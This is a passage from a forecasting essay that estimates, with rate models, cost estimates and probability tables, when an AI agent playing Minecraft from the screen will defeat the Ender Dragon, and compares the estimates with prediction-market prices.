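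The start of the dragon's delay is also debatable. I count it from the first kill by an agent based on a language model, but a trader on Manifold described a hard-coded bot that had already finished the game. The market's creator ruled on such bots on 29 September 2025, apparently in reply to the trader, so the bot's kill is at least 14 months old.

To turn the table into a rate, divide the number of screen successes by the years spent waiting for them:

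λ = successes / years of waiting

The four games in which code came first give one success in 18.8 years, or 0.05 a year, for a median wait of 13 years. But no one seems to have made a serious public attempt at Dota 2 or StarCraft II from the screen, so those years are weak evidence of difficulty. Without those two games, the rate is one success in about four years, or 0.25 a year, and the median wait is 2.8 years. Also counting the diamond tools as a success with no wait raises the rate to 0.49 a year and shortens the median wait to 1.4 years.

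The reference class is a weak guide because its estimates range from 1.4 to 13 years. The forecast starts from the middle figure, 0.25, which puts the median in September 2029 for both versions. It accounts separately for the chance that nobody tries.

### The present position

The best result on the dragon task, 16 of 24 milestones, came from a harness that almost meets the loose criteria. To meet them, Su and colleagues would mainly have to remove the list of nearby creatures and any command that depends on it. The agents also wrote scripts that would be useful later. One cuts a staircase. Another extends a bridge one block at a time, and GPT-6 Astra called it nine times to cross to a lava pool without losing any health. Destroying the crystals in the End takes the same kind of careful movement at a height.

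In a separate test, the same researchers gave agents plenty of obsidian and 6,000 steps to build and enter a Nether portal. Only the agent with their full memory system succeeded. This is a good sign that such an agent can follow a plan in three dimensions, though it is a single case on a cleared platform.

A longer run went less well. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (2026) describes a 141-hour Minecraft test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. GPT-6 Astra never recovered after an exploding creature called a Creeper destroyed the chest where the model kept its best items and the bed that set its respawn point. More playing time helps an agent only if it can protect or replace what it has collected.

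This position is still far better than a team would normally have so soon after the first win through code, so the loose rate goes up fourfold. The strict rate goes up by only half, because agents that meet the strict interface conditions have mostly done short tasks, and VPT's 2.5 per cent success rate for a diamond pickaxe is still the best documented result on a long one.

### The untested fights

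None of Su and colleagues' main runs killed a blaze, and no documented agent has fought the dragon from pixels. The Gemini team had access to the dragon's internal state and still lost 69 lives to it on Easy difficulty.

Combat lowers the rate by a quarter for the loose version. Pausing the game reduces a fight to a series of aiming problems, the agent can recover from dying, and it may choose Easy difficulty. Peaceful would be a poor choice because it removes the blazes, which the agent needs. Under the strict rules, the agent has to aim, dodge and watch the edge of the island in real time, and monsters hit harder. This lowers the strict rate by 60 per cent and moves the median from October 2028 to July 2031, which is later than the starting point.

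### The pace of new models

The rate is unlikely to stay constant through 2029, because agents are improving. In Su and colleagues' harness, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra added 5.3 milestones. Agents are also getting faster. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

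The forecast therefore lets the rate double every year:

P(kill within t years) = s × (1 − e^(−λ(2ᵗ − 1) / ln 2))

Here λ is today's rate, and s is the chance that someone makes a sustained attempt whose result meets the criteria. Doubling once a year is a guess. I chose a much slower pace than the growth of METR's time horizon because that trend comes mainly from software tasks and is weak evidence about aiming.

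Faster models alone won't keep up with the game in real time soon. Su and colleagues' slowest runs took 28 times as long as the game time they covered, and closing that gap would take more than five further speedups of the size OpenAI reports. A strict win more likely needs a small, fast model or screen-reading scripts to play between the large model's decisions.

### What a run costs

Half an hour of the dragon task cost $108 with Claude Opus 5 and the best memory system. If an agent needs 45 hours, as the median human player does, the cost at that rate is about $9,700. GPT-6 Astra could cost more. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives its price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The Claude run used 47 million tokens in half an hour, so 45 hours would take about 4.2 billion, which would cost $42,000 even if every token were billed at the input price. Discounts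 for repeated input would lower that a lot. In the Gemini run, 91 per cent of the input came from a cache.

Money is therefore a minor obstacle for a laboratory, but not for a hobbyist who expects to fail several times. Time may matter more. At 14 hours of waiting for each half-hour of play, 45 hours of play would take more than seven weeks, and an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five would need most of a year if its attempts ran one after another. This delay lowers the loose rate by a fifth. The strict rate stays the same because a game that never pauses takes only 45 hours.

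### Who is trying

Interest is high now. Within about two months in autumn 2026, Google DeepMind and two independent developers reported killing the dragon, and Vals AI's test attracted press coverage. But none of the three winning projects is known to have played from the screen. Notebookcheck sees Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek concentrating on coding, browsers and other tools rather than games. The DeepMind run suggests that this description oversimplifies Google's work, but that team presented the dragon as a test of long coding projects, which gives it no reason to repeat the kill from the screen.

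A strict win would also bring less prestige, because the press has already reported that AI has beaten Minecraft. A team would have to care about conditions that most readers will not notice. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are the precedents for this. The forecast sets s at 90 per cent for the loose version and 80 per cent for the strict one.

| Step | Loose: change | Loose: median date | Strict: change | Strict: median date |
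| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference class | 0.25 a year | September 2029 | 0.25 a year | September 2029 |
| Present position | × 4 | August 2027 | × 1.5 | October 2028 |
| Untested fights | × 0.75 | November 2027 | × 0.4 | July 2031 |
| New models | Doubles yearly | August 2027 | Doubles yearly | December 2028 |
| Cost of a run | × 0.8 | October 2027 | None | December 2028 |
| Teams trying | s = 90% | November 2027 | s = 80% | May 2029 |

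### Probabilities by date

| Dragon killed by the end of | Loose version | Strict version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2027 | 31% | 8% |
| 2027 | 55% | 17% |
| 2028 | 84% | 40% |
| 2029 | 90% | 64% |
| 2030 | 90% | 77% |

The loose column stops at 90 per cent because of the value chosen for s. This does not mean there is a 10 per cent chance that the feat is impossible.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them carry the forecast. These are the probabilities for the end of 2028:

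| Assumption changed | Loose version | Strict version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 40% |
| The rate never rises | 64% | 21% |
| Dota 2 and StarCraft II count in the reference class | 40% | 11% |
| Diamond tools count as a success with no wait | 90% | 60% |
| The fights are no harder than other steps | 88% | 66% |

The choice of reference class affects the forecast most, which is a weakness because it rests on only five cases. Including Dota 2 and StarCraft II also partly double-counts the lack of attempts, which s already allows for. For the strict version, the assumption about combat matters second most. It is also the easiest to test, because researchers could start an agent in the End with good equipment and see how it does.

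### Comparison with the markets

No known market covers the dragon under either set of criteria. The closest one still open is Manifold's market on a sub-ten-minute win before 2028. It stood at 44 per cent in March 2026, before any of the autumn's dragon kills. In the illustration, the probability of a strict win by the same date, with no time limit, is 17 per cent.

The rules account for much of the gap. The market allows hard-coded bots and lets software report the blocks and creatures in view as data, which removes the hardest parts of playing from pixels. A trader in Manifold's before-2027 version noted that the chance could be close to zero if the rules allowed only a human player's view and controls.

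The loose forecast of 55 per cent is closer to the market price, but the two still look hard to reconcile. If both were right, and if any team able to win in ten minutes could also win slowly from the screen, then a ten-minute win would also happen in four out of five cases where a loose win happens by the end of 2027. That share seems far too high for a feat that only expert speedrunners manage. Either the market price was too high in March or the loose forecast is too low. The first is more likely, because the market is small and its price had swung widely.

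The FTL market has an interface closer to these criteria. In May 2026 it gave a 25 per cent chance of a win by the end of the year. That price came from about six traders and predates GPT-6 Astra, so it is almost no evidence about the dragon kill. It does suggest that people lower their estimates when they read "screen input", even for a game that can be paused.

### What should change the forecast

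| Observation | Direction | Version most affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent kills a blaze from the screen without agent-written scripts | Earlier | Strict |
| A pixel-based agent finds a diamond in over 50% of episodes with a running clock | Earlier | Strict |
| An agent that starts in the End with good equipment destroys the crystals from the screen | Earlier | Both |
| A new model passes 20 of the 24 milestones in an unchanged harness | Earlier | Loose |
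| Someone wins under the loose criteria | Earlier | Strict |
| A laboratory or sponsor offers a prize for a win from pixels | Earlier | Both |
| Agents with ten hours of game time still stop at the 16th milestone | Later | Loose |
| Newer models score higher on general tests but no higher on the dragon task | Later | Both |
| Several well-funded attempts fail in the End | Later | Both |
| A year passes with no reported attempt | Later | Strict |

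Either of the first two would justify roughly doubling the strict rate, which would raise the probability by the end of 2028 from 40 to 60 per cent. Both together would raise it to 75 per cent. If ten-hour runs still stopped at the Nether, that would justify halving the loose rate, which would cut its probability by the end of 2027 from 55 to 34 per cent.

Silence should count as well. If 2027 ends without a loose win, Bayes' rule lowers the 90 per cent chance of a sustained, qualifying attempt to

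0.9 × 0.384 / (0.9 × 0.384 + 0.1) = 78%

where 0.384 is the chance of still waiting at that point if such an attempt is coming. A forecaster who leaves s at 90 per cent year after year would keep predicting a win that nobody is working on.
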